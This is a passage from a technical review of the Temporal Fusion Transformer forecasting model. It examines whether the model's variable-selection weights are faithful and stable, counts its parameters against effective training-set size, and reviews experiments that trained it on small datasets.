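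SHAP's averaging matters when inputs overlap. Suppose two thermometers carry identical information, and either one alone improves a forecast by 10 points. Removing one thermometer at a time changes nothing, so both look useless. SHAP credits each thermometer with 10 points when it is added first and none when it is added second, for an average of 5. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reports this weakness of one-at-a-time tests in LSTMs, Transformers and linear models. Its SHAP-based scores gave a more reliable order for deleting data from new windows. The weakness also affects permutation importance, a popular test that shuffles one input at a time and measures how much the error grows.

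Hertel and colleagues wrote a program that generates hourly electricity demand from known rules. Demand depends on its own past, the hour, the day of the week, the month, holidays and a multiplier. Two other inputs are pure noise. They trained the networks on 100,000 samples, each with one week of history and one week to forecast. To find each input's true importance, they applied SHAP to the program itself. They hid an input by redrawing it 1,000 times and averaging the resulting demand.

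The SHAPformer paper compared TFT's weights with explanations from SHAPformer and from three standard versions of SHAP applied to an ordinary Transformer. SHAPformer trains with random groups of inputs hidden, so it can forecast from any subset of inputs and produce exact SHAP values.

| Method | Network explained | Error in importance | Instability, load | Instability, price | Seconds per explanation, load |
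|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection weights | TFT | 8.04 | 5.57 | 5.39 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP | Transformer | 11.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 136.65 |
| PermutationSHAP | Transformer | 7.98 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 484.34 |
| WindowSHAP | Transformer | 5.41 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 3.54 |
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 0.60 |

The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between an input's reported share of importance and its true share. With eight inputs, the average share is 12.5%, so TFT's error of about 8 points is large. Hertel and colleagues found that TFT's past weights, its future weights, and linear combinations of the two all failed to resemble the true shares. TFT also gave some weight to the noise inputs, because softmax makes every weight positive.

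TFT and the ordinary Transformer tied for the lowest forecast error on the synthetic data, so poor forecasting doesn't explain this result. A network can forecast well while its selection weights give a misleading ranking of what drives the series.

In the table, TFT's weights compare more favorably with PermutationSHAP and KernelSHAP than with SHAPformer. PermutationSHAP had about the same error as the weights, and KernelSHAP did worse, at several thousand times the computing time. Both methods change inputs independently, which can create impossible data, such as a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon. SHAP is therefore not automatically a reliable standard for explaining TFT.

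Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be true to the model without being true to the data. For example, a network could infer the hour from the shape of past demand and make little use of the hour input. An explanation of that network should give the hour a low score, even though the hour matters in the program that generated the data. Their test shows that users shouldn't read TFT's weights as the causes of the series, but it is weaker evidence about whether the weights describe TFT's own calculation.

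Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, report that the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters have poor faithfulness. They offer a new model that makes its forecasts using 14% to 20% of the observations. Explanations are easier to trust when a model discards the rest of its input, as this one does and TFT does not.

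Some researchers have explained a trained TFT by changing its inputs instead of reading its internal weights. *Population Age Group Sensitivity for COVID-19 Infections with Deep Learning* (2023) uses the Morris method, which changes one input slightly and divides the resulting change in the forecast by the size of the input change. *Validation, Robustness, and Accuracy of Perturbation-Based Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024) describes the set-up, in which the model used eight age-group inputs from 3,142 US counties and forecast the next 15 days of cases from the past 13. The forecasts were most sensitive to the groups aged 18–29, 30–39 and 40–49, which also had the most cases in official figures.

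The Morris method measures an effect on the forecast, which selection weights don't. But a match with official figures mainly makes the ranking plausible. The network might respond to the number of young adults because counties with many of them differ in other ways, such as having large universities. The method also changes one age group while holding the others fixed, so it has the same trouble with correlated inputs as other one-at-a-time tests.

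### Do the weights stay the same after retraining?

Hertel and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starts. They used two real datasets, electricity demand in part of Germany and electricity prices for Germany and Luxembourg. The instability columns in the table give the standard deviation of each input's importance over the five runs, averaged over the inputs. TFT's figure was about 5.5 percentage points on both datasets, roughly three times SHAPformer's and at least six times that of any SHAP method applied to the Transformer.

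If the grocery weights varied by 5.5 points between runs, the order of the four largest median weights among the future inputs could easily change. These are 0.220 for national holidays, 0.170 for promotions, 0.155 for the month and 0.151 for local holidays. Past log sales would probably still rank first among the past inputs, since their weight is 0.324 and the next largest is 0.138.

TFT's forecasts varied too. The preprint of *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) gives TFT's error on electricity demand as 391 megawatts with a standard deviation of 50, compared with 263 and 9 for the Transformer. Some of TFT's five networks were clearly better than others, so they may have relied on different inputs. In that case the changing weights would accurately describe each network but would still be a poor guide to electricity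 demand. A user who trains only one network wouldn't know whether to believe its description of demand.

Replacing TFT's weights with an outside explanation method won't necessarily make the ranking of inputs stable, because other kinds of explanation can also change when the network changes. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a similar experiment with LSTMs that read a sequence in both directions. The researchers trained five networks from different random starts and used a separate explanation method to score the importance of their inputs. The scores varied a great deal between networks, but much less when only the explanation method's random start changed.

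Instability makes it hard to compare separately trained networks. Ke, Duan and Qian (2024), in *Interpretable mixture of experts for time series prediction*, trained one TFT for normal traffic and another for traffic disrupted by incidents, on 181 road segments in Maryland. They interpreted each network's weights to see how the two conditions differ. This is a sensible way to study unusual periods when their dates are known. But two networks trained on the same condition might also have different weights, so a convincing comparison needs several networks for each condition, with weights that differ more between conditions than within each one.

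### Do they become less stable with less data?

None of these experiments varied the size of the training set, so they give no direct evidence on whether TFT's weights become less stable with less data. Hertel and colleagues used two real datasets, with about four and three years of hourly training data. TFT was almost equally unstable on both, but the datasets are too close in size and too different in content to show whether the amount of data matters.

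The weights may be less reliable when training data is scarce. With fewer examples, more combinations of inputs fit the data about equally well, and the random initialisation has more influence on which one the network ends up using. Layer normalisation could make this worse, because it gives even an untrained network unequal weights. If the scores of four inputs happen to be evenly spaced, the normalised scores are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the weights are 0.61, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04. Averaging over a test set would reduce some of these differences, but a network that has learned very little can still produce what looks like a clear ranking.

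The check is quick with a small dataset. At the speed that Eisenach and colleagues measured for the grocery network, a pass through 2,000 windows would take about 3.5 seconds. A user could train five networks from different random starts and compare their rankings before drawing any conclusion from one of them. Repeating this with half the data would show whether the weights for that problem depend on the size of the training set.

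## Why might it need a large training set, and how should the data be counted?

Whether TFT is too big for a dataset depends on how many parameters the network has and how many separate examples the dataset contains, and both numbers are easy to get wrong. PyTorch Forecasting's *Demand forecasting with the Temporal Fusion Transformer*, a tutorial on monthly drinks sales, makes the usual argument that TFT is a large model and will therefore do much better with more data. But the tutorial's network has only 29,400 parameters, about 1% as many as the TFT that Chen and colleagues trained on M5.

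### Counting the parameters

Lim and colleagues don't give a parameter count, but their equations are enough to work one out. The calculation below leaves out the embeddings, the bias vectors b, and other terms that grow only in proportion to the state size d. Nearly all the remaining weights are in d × d matrices, so the calculation counts them in units of d².

A GRN has four such matrices, or five if it takes a context vector. An LSTM has eight, because each of its three gates and its new information needs one matrix for the current input and one for the previous output. The GRNs that score the inputs are larger. With m inputs, the first matrix takes m vectors laid end to end, so it has m × d² entries. Electricity has one static, four past and three future inputs:

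| Part of the network | Weights, in units of d² |
|---|---|
| One GRN for each of the 8 inputs | 32 |
| Three GRNs that score the inputs | 13 |
| Four GRNs that make the context vectors | 16 |
| Two LSTMs | 16 |
| Static enrichment | 5 |
| Attention with four heads | 2.5 |
| GRN after attention | 4 |
| Three gated skip connections | 6 |
| Total | 94.5 |

This gives about 2.4 million parameters at the state size of 160 that Lim and colleagues chose, and about 24,000 at PyTorch Forecasting's default of 16. Nearly half the weights are in variable selection, and fewer than 3% are in attention.

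Every extra input adds 5d² weights, four for its own GRN and one for the wider scoring matrix. With four attention heads and m inputs in total, the count is

$$P \approx (54.5+5m)\,d^2.$$

A known future input adds weights in two places, because it enters the selection networks for both the past and the future. One promotion flag would therefore add 256,000 weights to the Electricity network at a state size of 160, but only 2,560 at a state size of 16. The Retail network, with 28 inputs and a state size of 240, has about 11.2 million weights. The Volatility network has about 3.1 million, more than the Electricity network, although its dataset is the smallest of the four.

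### Counting the windows

The 500,000 Electricity windows come from 370 customers over 243 days, from January through August 2014. Each customer has 5,832 hourly readings, which makes about 2.2 million in all, fewer than the number of parameters in the network. The windows are 192 hours long and overlap, so each reading is, on average, a target in five or six windows and part of the look-back in 39.

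The table compares several ways of counting the same data. The Volatility column assumes 31 indices and 252 trading days a year from 2000 to 2015.

| | Electricity | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Possible windows, with overlaps | 2.1 million | 117,000 |
| Separate periods as long as one forecast | 90,000 | 25,000 |
| Windows that don't overlap | 11,100 | 465 |
| Parameters in the chosen network | 2.4 million | 3.1 million |

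The last two rows best support the view that TFT needs a lot of data. For Volatility, the network has more than 6,000 parameters for every non-overlapping window.

Small datasets shrink in the same way. The drinks tutorial counts about 20,000 samples, but these are monthly records, 60 for each of 350 pairings of a product with a sales agency. Training uses the first 54 months and a full window takes 30, so each series holds only one non-overlapping window, for a total of 350. In the tutorial's printed output, the trained network has a mean absolute error of 359, compared with 293 for repeating the last month's sales. The accompanying text describes TFT as beating this baseline, so that text may date from an earlier run. A single run can't show that the shortage of data caused the poor result.

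### How much is an overlapping window worth?

Counting only non-overlapping windows is severe, because a window that starts a day later still adds a new day to forecast.

*Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains why a new observation in a time series adds less than an independent example would. If the past already predicts tomorrow's value fairly well, observing that value adds little information. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, estimate that the number of independent fragments grows roughly with D/H, where D is the number of sliding windows and H is the length of the look-back. For Electricity, D/H is 2.1 million divided by 168, or about 12,400, which is close to the number of non-overlapping windows.

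Statisticians call the equivalent number of independent observations the effective sample size. There is a standard approximation for a series in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus fresh random noise:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.8, then 18,000 readings are equivalent to 2,000 independent ones. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) also uses a stricter count, called blocking, which keeps only examples far enough apart to be nearly independent. With a look-back of 32 steps, blocking keeps about one example in 78, which leaves 230 of the 18,000.

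Gahtan and Bronstein then trained convolutional networks on simulated series with equal effective sample sizes. At an effective size of 2,000, the average gap between test and training error was 0.018 for strongly correlated series (ρ = 0.8) and 0.074 for weakly correlated ones (ρ = 0.2). They suggest that the networks exploit the regularity in strongly correlated data. But the strongly correlated series had 18,000 readings and the weakly correlated ones had 3,000, so a simpler explanation is that the formula for effective sample size discounts correlated readings too heavily. The formula measures how precisely the readings determine an average, whereas a forecaster learns from the part of each reading that the past doesn't predict. In these simulations, that part is independent from one reading to the next.

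A theorem in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) points the same way. It shows that dividing the sample size by the block length describes a worst case, in which every observation is an exact repeat of others in its block. For squared error and a wide range of models, slowly fading dependence mainly raises the initial amount of data needed. Beyond that point, it no longer reduces the sample size in the main term of the error. The theorem doesn't settle the matter for TFT, because TFT uses the quantile loss and real series change over time in ways the theorem rules out.

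Electricity's effective sample size is probably between 11,100 and 500,000. It could be even lower, because the 370 customers share the same weather and holidays. The 465 windows for Volatility have the same problem, since stock markets tend to fall together.

### Different shortages affect different parts

A single number also hides what kind of data is missing.

| What is short | Example | Part of TFT under most strain |
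|---|---|---|
| Series | 31 stock indices in three regions | static embeddings and context vectors |
| Length of each history | a product launched 100 days ago, with 120-day windows | LSTM and attention |
| Repetitions of an event | one Christmas in the records | holiday embeddings and selection of future inputs |
| Observations per covariate | 172 laboratory results for each patient | variable selection networks |
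| Extreme outcomes | few days above the 99% quantile | output weights of the outer quantiles |

More series don't necessarily help with rare events. Retail has far more series than the other datasets, but its training period runs only from 1 January to 1 December 2015, so it doesn't include Christmas. If every window lies within those dates, the first 90 days can serve only as history, and the earliest day the network learns to forecast is 1 April. The test period was roughly January, so TFT and the models that Lim and colleagues trained alongside it had to forecast a month they had never forecast in training. Adding another year of data for the same products would have changed that, but adding another 100,000 products from the same year wouldn't have.

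When histories are short, shortening the look-back window makes room for more training windows, and Shi and colleagues find that it can also improve accuracy. A longer look-back gives the model more information, but examples can then differ in more ways, and a small dataset covers fewer of them. In their experiments, the best look-back grew with the amount of training data and varied a lot between datasets. For a linear model, it was under 30 steps on exchange rates, but over 300 on the ETTh1 electricity transformer data with only 11% of the training set.

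Only about 10 of every 1,000 days lie above the 99% quantile, and TFT has to learn from them which inputs make such a day more likely. In stock-market data, extreme days also come in clusters, so the many extreme values across all 31 indices in the autumn of 2008 are closer to one example than to hundreds. A user with little data could reasonably forecast the 10% and 90% quantiles instead of the 1% and 99%.

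### Why the parameter count may mislead

A large weight count can overstate a network's flexibility, as it does for the Volatility network. The network's only static input is the region (the Americas, Europe or Asia). The layers that process this input have 22d² weights, or about 563,000, nearly a fifth of the network. Once training ends, they can produce only three sets of four context vectors, a total of 1,920 numbers. Because these layers receive only three distinct inputs, most of their weights can't be fitting separate chance patterns in the data.

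TFT also reuses its weights. It applies the same GRN to past consumption at all 168 hours of the look-back and for all 370 customers, so a single window uses that GRN 168 times. A linear model that connected each of Electricity's 745 input numbers to each of its 72 outputs would need 53,640 weights, more than twice as many as a TFT with a state size of 16. Sharing weights stops the network from learning a different rule for each hour, although it doesn't make the 168 hours independent.

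Users can also shrink the network. The state sizes that Lim and colleagues tried give networks with about 9,500 to 9.7 million parameters for Electricity. For Volatility, the search selected a state size of 160, the same as for Electricity, with a higher dropout rate. If parameter count were a good guide to overfitting, one of the smaller networks should have performed best. The search covered few of the possible settings, so this evidence is only suggestive.

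Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a flexible model need not overfit if its training is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit the data. Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to the 15th power and a penalty that grows with the power. It does at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every training size tried, because it uses the high powers only when they are needed to fit the data.

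Wilson's polynomial is penalized for every high power it uses, but TFT's loss has no penalty for open gates, and with ordinary starting weights the gates begin about half open. Any preference TFT has for simple solutions must therefore come mostly from dropout, early stopping and the gradual nature of training. Those help other networks just as much, so the gates alone are a weak reason to expect TFT to work well with little data. Removing the gates had only a small effect in the 2019 ablation, which fits this view.

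Early stopping may sometimes make a network seem to need more data when it actually needs more training. In *Deep Double Descent for Time Series Forecasting*, Assandri, Heshmati and Yaman (2023) trained several forecasting Transformers for longer than usual and found that overfitting could reverse with more passes through the data.

### When does pooling series help?

The case for training one TFT on many series rests on theory by Montero-Manso and Hyndman. Suppose there are K series, each worth N independent observations, and errors range from 0 to 1. A local model for each series chooses among |H| possible functions, and one global model chooses among |J|. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new data satisfies

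$$\begin{aligned}
E_{\text{new}}^{\text{local}} &< E_{\text{train}}^{\text{local}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}\\
E_{\text{new}}^{\text{global}} &< E_{\text{train}}^{\text{global}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|J|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}
\end{aligned}$$

The square-root term limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. For local models, K, the number of series, appears in both the numerator and the denominator and almost cancels, so having more series hardly helps. For the global model, K appears only in the denominator, so the limit shrinks as series are added. A global model can therefore be much more complex than any one local model and still generalise better. The series can be very different from one another, but the proof requires them to be independent.

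Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested this on standard collections of series. On 617 monthly series from the M1 forecasting competition, one linear model with 25 weights, fitted to all of them together, forecast better than established methods that fit each series separately. One of those methods, automatic ARIMA, used about 1,600 parameters across the set. The shared model also picked up yearly patterns that can't be detected from a short series alone. They estimate that fitting a single series by least squares realistically takes 10 to 100 times as many observations as parameters.

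These results support pooling, but they don't show that TFT is a safe choice. A parameter stored in 64 bits has about 2⁶⁴ possible values, so ln|J| is about 44 times the number of parameters. For the Electricity network, the square root is about 70 with 11,100 independent windows and still about 10 with all 500,000. For a linear model with 25 weights and 11,100 windows, it is 0.22. Errors on this scale can't exceed 1, so the formula guarantees nothing about TFT, even though TFT had the lowest error in the 2019 comparison on Electricity. Gahtan and Bronstein likewise found that their worst-case limits were orders of magnitude above the gaps they measured. This kind of theory is useful for comparing local with global models, but it can't give a minimum dataset size for TFT.

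Pooling also doesn't help train every part of the network. Each Electricity customer's embedding row is learned only from that customer's windows, of which there are 30 if they don't overlap. A new customer has no trained row, however many others are in the data. For short or new series, a shared covariate, such as the type of customer, is safer than an identity number.

### What should a learning curve look like?

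A learning curve can tell these arguments apart. Shi and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the errors of linear models, a convolutional network and a Transformer on several public datasets:

$$\text{error}(D)=A+\frac{B}{D^{\alpha}}$$

D is the amount of training data, A is the error that remains no matter how much data is added, and α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks as D grows. In their theory, a network with few data in effect finds the most similar past example and copies its outcome, so α is 2 divided by the number of independent quantities needed to describe a look-back window. With 10 such quantities, α is 0.2, and halving the error above A takes 32 times as much data. With ample data, the network averages out noise instead, α rises to 1, and halving that error takes only twice as much data. They did not test TFT.

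If the parameter count determines how much data TFT needs, a large TFT should have a much higher test error than a linear model on small training sets and a lower one on large sets. A smaller TFT should overtake the linear model with less data, but its error should level off at a higher value. Training error should be low at every size, and far below test error on the small training sets. If gates, dropout and tuning work as Lim and colleagues hoped, TFT should perform about as well as the linear model on small training sets and never much worse on larger ones.

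If the argument about overlap is right, the source of the extra data should matter more than the number of windows. Cutting more windows from the same months should barely reduce error, as with MQTransformer's small gain from 20 million Retail windows, while adding new months or new series should reduce it more. For rare events, error should fall in steps. Errors at Christmas would stay high through eleven months of extra data, then drop when the next Christmas enters the training set. An average over the whole year could hide this pattern.

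Correlation between neighbouring readings should raise the curve of error against training-set size without changing its steepness. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws*, derive this for kernel regression, a method that forecasts from similar past examples, and check it on simulated series. Strongly correlated series had higher errors at each training-set size, but the slopes on logarithmic axes were similar. If Ziemann and colleagues' result carries over to TFT, even this extra error should fade once there is enough data.

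All these predictions assume that the state size, dropout and look-back are retuned for each training set size. A TFT with 2.4 million parameters and a week of look-back may do badly on a tenth of the data even if a network with 24,000 parameters and two days of look-back would do well on it.

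## What happened in experiments with small or reduced training sets?

The closest thing to a learning curve for TFT comes from a study of an office building in Japan, *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models*. Researchers at MIT and Mitsubishi Electric kept the test period fixed and trained on the one week, four weeks, three months, six months or nine months just before it. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments with a single training set, which can't show whether the amount of data was the reason TFT did well or badly.

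### From one week to nine months in an office building

The building, SUSTIE, has four storeys and about 260 regular office workers. Sensors in eight zones recorded four quantities every 15 minutes: the number of people present, carbon dioxide, power for lighting and appliances, and energy for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). The researchers left out weekends because an empty office is sometimes trivial to forecast. Each model used the past 24 hours to forecast the next six. The researchers tested the models on the last 40 workdays of each season. With eight zones and four seasons, this gave 32 series for each quantity. The models forecast each series only from its own past, without weather data or readings from other sensors, so TFT lacked most of the inputs its design can use.

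The researchers mainly compared TFT with Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model with about 200 million parameters. They fine-tuned Chronos on the same weeks or months of data that they used to train TFT. For this experiment they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

With a long training period, TFT forecast occupancy about as accurately as fine-tuned Chronos. The researchers conclude that pretraining helps most with less than about six months of data. Below two months, Chronos lost accuracy more gradually than TFT or DeepAR did. The two-month mark is only approximate because the researchers tested no training period between four weeks and three months.

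Even nine months is a small training set by the standards of the 2019 experiments. Assuming 20 workdays a month and a separate network for each zone, the sizes were roughly:

| Training period | Time steps | Overlapping windows | Windows that don't overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 480 | 361 | 4 |
| Four weeks | 1,920 | 1,801 | 16 |
| Three months | 5,760 | 5,641 | 48 |
| Six months | 11,520 | 11,401 | 96 |
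| Nine months | 17,280 | 17,161 | 144 |

On these assumptions, TFT matched a fine-tuned pretrained model after about 17,000 overlapping windows, compared with the 450,000 that Lim and colleagues used for the grocery data. An office with a regular working day is probably much easier to learn than 135,000 grocery series, so 17,000 windows might not be enough elsewhere. But the result suggests that TFT doesn't always need hundreds of thousands of windows.

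The rapid decline below two months isn't unique to TFT either, because DeepAR, a simpler network, declined too. This suggests that the main handicap was training from scratch rather than TFT's complexity. The experiment didn't include linear regression or gradient-boosted trees, so it can't show how much data TFT needs to outperform a simpler kind of model.

### Results with three months of data

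The main comparison in the building study used three months of training data. The study's MASE divides a model's error by the error of a baseline that repeats the value from 24 hours earlier, so a score of 0.20 means the model's error is one fifth of the baseline's.

| Quantity | N-BEATS | DeepAR | TFT | Chronos, zero-shot | Chronos, fine-tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
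| Carbon dioxide | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Lighting and appliances | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| HVAC | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

N-BEATS is a network of feedforward layers, with no recurrence or attention. Of the three networks trained from scratch, TFT had the lowest error, or tied for the lowest, on all four quantities. If TFT needed more data than other neural networks, it should have done worse than them when trained on only three months of data from one zone. But its lead over DeepAR was small for three of the quantities, so it is safer to conclude only that TFT did no worse.

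Zero-shot Chronos did badly on occupancy partly because it had only 24 hours of history, too little to show that the pattern repeats daily. Its forecasts improved with up to five workdays of history. TFT also had only 24 hours of history for each forecast, but it could learn the daily pattern from its three months of training data.

Fine-tuned Chronos had a lower occupancy MASE than TFT in all eight zones when averaged over the seasons. The two models were closer on weighted quantile loss, which scores the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. TFT did better in two zones, tied in two and did worse in four. The researchers note that TFT trains on quantile loss directly, whereas Chronos sorts values into narrow bins and learns to predict the right bin. For a shop or building manager who needs quantiles, TFT's disadvantage is therefore smaller than it is on MASE.

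The researchers also drew learning curves for the other three quantities. For carbon dioxide and for lighting and appliances, they report that fine-tuned Chronos was generally more accurate and less variable than TFT, and that its advantage was larger when training data were scarce. The finding that TFT catches up is therefore clearest for occupancy.

Several details make the exact shape of these curves uncertain. A longer training period adds older data from other seasons, so the kind of data changes as well as the amount. MASE divides a model's error by the naive forecast's error over the training period, and that divisor could also change with the period's length. This wouldn't affect comparisons between models at the same length, but it could change the slopes of the curves. The paper doesn't describe retuning TFT for each length, and a smaller network might have done better with one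 week of data.

The paper also reports using data from September 2023 to August 2024. Nine months of training data before an autumn test would have to start before September 2023, so the longest training periods must have either used older records or been tested on fewer seasons. If they were tested on fewer seasons, the points on a curve would not all come from the same test data.

### A new zone with no data of its own

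Some sites that need forecasts have no historical data. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, name the need for large amounts of data as the first of four obstacles to machine learning in power systems, because such models tend to perform poorly at new sites with little data. The SUSTIE researchers tested forecasting without local history by training on three months of data from a second-floor zone and forecasting for a zone on another floor.

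TFT's occupancy MASE was 0.271 on the third floor and 0.250 on the fourth, compared with 0.229 and 0.213 for Chronos fine-tuned with LoRA. Across the four quantities and two floors, Chronos's error was 3% to 26% lower than TFT's. The quantile results were again closer, and TFT was slightly ahead for lighting and appliances on the fourth floor, with 0.256 compared with 0.261 for Chronos.

The results changed most for carbon dioxide. TFT's MASE was 0.02 in the main comparison but about 0.35 in the new zones, and Chronos's rose to between 0.25 and 0.29. TFT's quantile loss rose much less, from 0.04 to at most 0.10, so part of the jump in MASE probably comes from how MASE is scaled.

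This is a hard test for TFT, because a network can't learn how zones differ from one zone's data. A natural remedy would be to train on several zones together, with each room's floor and use as static covariates. The experiment didn't include this, so its results are better evidence about training on a single series than about TFT with a well-chosen training set.

### How long before a household model beats a simple rule?

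*Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) also gives a rule of thumb in months. It compares deep learning models with persistence, a forecast that repeats an earlier value and so needs no training. With nine months of data or more, the deep learning models had a normalised error 1.8 to 2.0 percentage points lower than persistence. The improvement levelled off at about 12 months.

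These thresholds are for deep models as a group, so they are only a rough guide to TFT. Their timing suggests that training on every season may matter as much as the number of samples. After 12 months, a household model has seen each season once. A second winter adds as many samples as the first but fewer new conditions. If seasonal coverage does matter this much, the second year of data would probably improve the model less than the first.

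The study also trained some models on synthetic household load profiles first, which noticeably reduced the error when only two months of real data were available. As with Chronos, training on related series partly made up for the missing months.

### Seven times as many samples from the same years

In *Rethinking deep learning*, Nie, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether the size of the training set limited TFT's performance. They estimated the water stored in 515 river basins around the world, including soil moisture, groundwater, snow and surface water. They trained TFT on all the basins together and compared it with a separate linear regression for each basin.

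In the main task, each model estimates the current month's storage from 12 months of rainfall, temperature, leaf cover and soil moisture. The models don't receive past storage values, so the task is closer to filling in a missing measurement than to forecasting. The data come in two versions, one from a physical simulation alone and one corrected with satellite observations.

Linear regression did best overall on both versions, followed by TFT. Each regression had 60 inputs and only about 144 months of training data, while TFT trained on 55,620 samples. A single regression for all the basins did worst, because the basins differed too much for one set of linear weights to fit them all. TFT handled those differences much better.

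To test whether TFT had too little training data, Nie and colleagues switched from monthly to daily inputs, which raised the number of training samples nearly sevenfold, to 375,435. They also changed the target to the average storage over the last 30 days, because a single day's value may be too noisy. TFT still did not beat the linear regressions, and they concluded that training set size was not the main factor limiting its performance.

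That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The daily samples came from the same years and basins as the monthly ones, and two 30-day averages that end a day apart share 29 days. Eisenach and colleagues had also found that extra windows from the same period helped only slightly on the grocery data. Nie and colleagues showed that sampling the same history more often didn't fix TFT's poor results. Ten more years of data, or many more basins, could have had a different effect.

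The daily experiment also changed the task and lengthened the input from 12 steps to 365, but kept the network settings chosen for monthly data. TFT did not train on every available day, since the number of samples works out at 729 per basin and ten years of daily data contain about 3,290 possible windows.

The linear regressions also had an advantage in the main comparison because they trained on data from 2003 to 2015, while TFT trained on 2003 to 2012 and used the next three years to decide when to stop training. In basins where pumping steadily drains the groundwater, the years just before the test period are probably the most useful. A fairer test would retrain TFT on all 13 years once its settings were fixed.

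Other results from the same study suggest that the choice of inputs and the horizon mattered more than the number of samples. When Nie and colleagues removed the input that records a sample's position in time, TFT's root mean squared error rose by 23% in the 201 basins with a significant downward trend. In a separate forecasting test, linear regression was the most accurate up to three months ahead, but TFT overtook it at longer horizons, a reversal that the size of the training set would not explain.

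Only the simple model showed signs of overfitting. With 18 months of history instead of 12, each local regression had 84 inputs and slightly fewer months to learn from. The regressions' accuracy fell significantly, while TFT's barely changed. Pooling data from 515 basins seems to have protected TFT from the shortage of data that hurt the regressions.

### A network that always gave the same answer

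In *Chain-structured neural architecture search for financial time series forecasting*, TFT gave the same answer for every input. The researchers used private datasets on Japanese, German and US bonds, each with about 4,000 business days and 1,000 input features. The task was to predict whether a target would rise or fall over the next five or ten days, depending on the dataset.

The researchers mainly blamed a lack of data, since a complex network can have tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters. They trained on the first 70% of each dataset, or about 2,800 days. Their explanation is reasonable but untested, because they did not train TFT on more or fewer days.

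Another possible explanation is that the inputs were uninformative, or too weakly informative to change the answer. Suppose prices rise on 54% of days, and the best possible forecast from the inputs puts the chance of a rise between 51% and 57% on any given day. A perfect model would then predict a rise every day, because the chance never falls below half. Its probabilities would still vary, and a score based on ranking days by probability would reflect this. The paper reports no such score for TFT, so it isn't clear whether the network had learned nothing or had learned something too weak to change its answer.

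The other networks' results show how weak the signal was. The paper measures them by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen rising day a higher probability than a randomly chosen falling day, so guessing scores 0.5. An LSTM had the best average test score for German bonds, 0.56, and a convolutional network had the best for Japanese bonds, 0.54. No network averaged above 0.5 on the US data, and the researchers suspect that the market changed near the end of the period. If it did, more training data from before the change might not have helped.

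The number of features is another likely cause. The parameter formula in the previous section gives about 1.3 million weights for a TFT of the original design with 1,000 inputs and a state size of only 16, and 99% of those weights exist because of the inputs. With 150 inputs, the total falls to about 206,000. The PyTorch Forecasting version, which the researchers used, needs fewer of these weights but still has to select among all the inputs.

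The simpler networks also overfitted heavily at first, and the researchers struggled to get any score above 0.5 even on validation data. Removing features that were just delayed or averaged versions of others cut the number of features by about a factor of three. Principal component analysis then combined correlated features into a smaller set, about 150 for Japan. These reductions helped even though the number of days stayed the same. The problem was therefore at least partly too few days for the number of features, which a user can fix by reducing the features instead of waiting for more data.

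TFT also wasn't part of the final studies, which produced the best results and covered feedforward, convolutional and LSTM networks. The researchers tuned TFT only with the tool that comes with its software library. In the final studies, they tried 300 configurations for each combination of network, dataset and search method, and trained each configuration 15 times from different random starts. They then retrained the best configurations 50 times.

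Repeated training mattered a lot on these data because scores depended on the random start. The researchers give the example of one design that could score 0.56 from one start and 0.48 from another. A fair test of their explanation would give TFT the reduced features and the same number of restarts, then train it on 1,400 and 2,800 days with the same test period. If TFT gave the constant answer only when trained on 1,400 days, lack of data would be the likely cause.

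### The same number of days, with a better result

TFT had the lowest error of the models tested on the Volatility dataset of Lim and colleagues, which also consists of daily financial data, with about 4,000 training days per index. Each index's history was only moderately longer than that of the bonds, so a short history alone doesn't explain why TFT did well on the indices but failed on the bonds.

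The two tasks differ in other ways. The volatility task has 31 series and 13 inputs, while the bond task has one target at a time and about 1,000 inputs. Volatility is also easier to forecast, since turbulent weeks in the stock market tend to follow one another, whereas a bond's direction is almost as hard to predict as a coin toss. Any of these differences could matter more than the number of days.

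The results on the Volatility dataset are good evidence that TFT can work when it has more parameters than samples, but weaker evidence that it is a good choice for small datasets. The other models tested on Volatility were all neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether TFT would have beaten a simple regression on past volatility.

### The 20,000-sample tutorial

PyTorch Forecasting presents its drinks-sales tutorial as a demonstration that TFT does a good job even on 20,000 samples, and adds that more data should help. The tutorial's printed output supports neither claim, because TFT did worse than the naive forecast and the tutorial never trains on a different amount of data.

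The network may also have performed poorly because it was undertrained. According to the training log, each pass used 50 batches of 128 windows. Training would have stopped early if the validation loss had gone ten passes without improving, but it ran to the limit of 50 passes.

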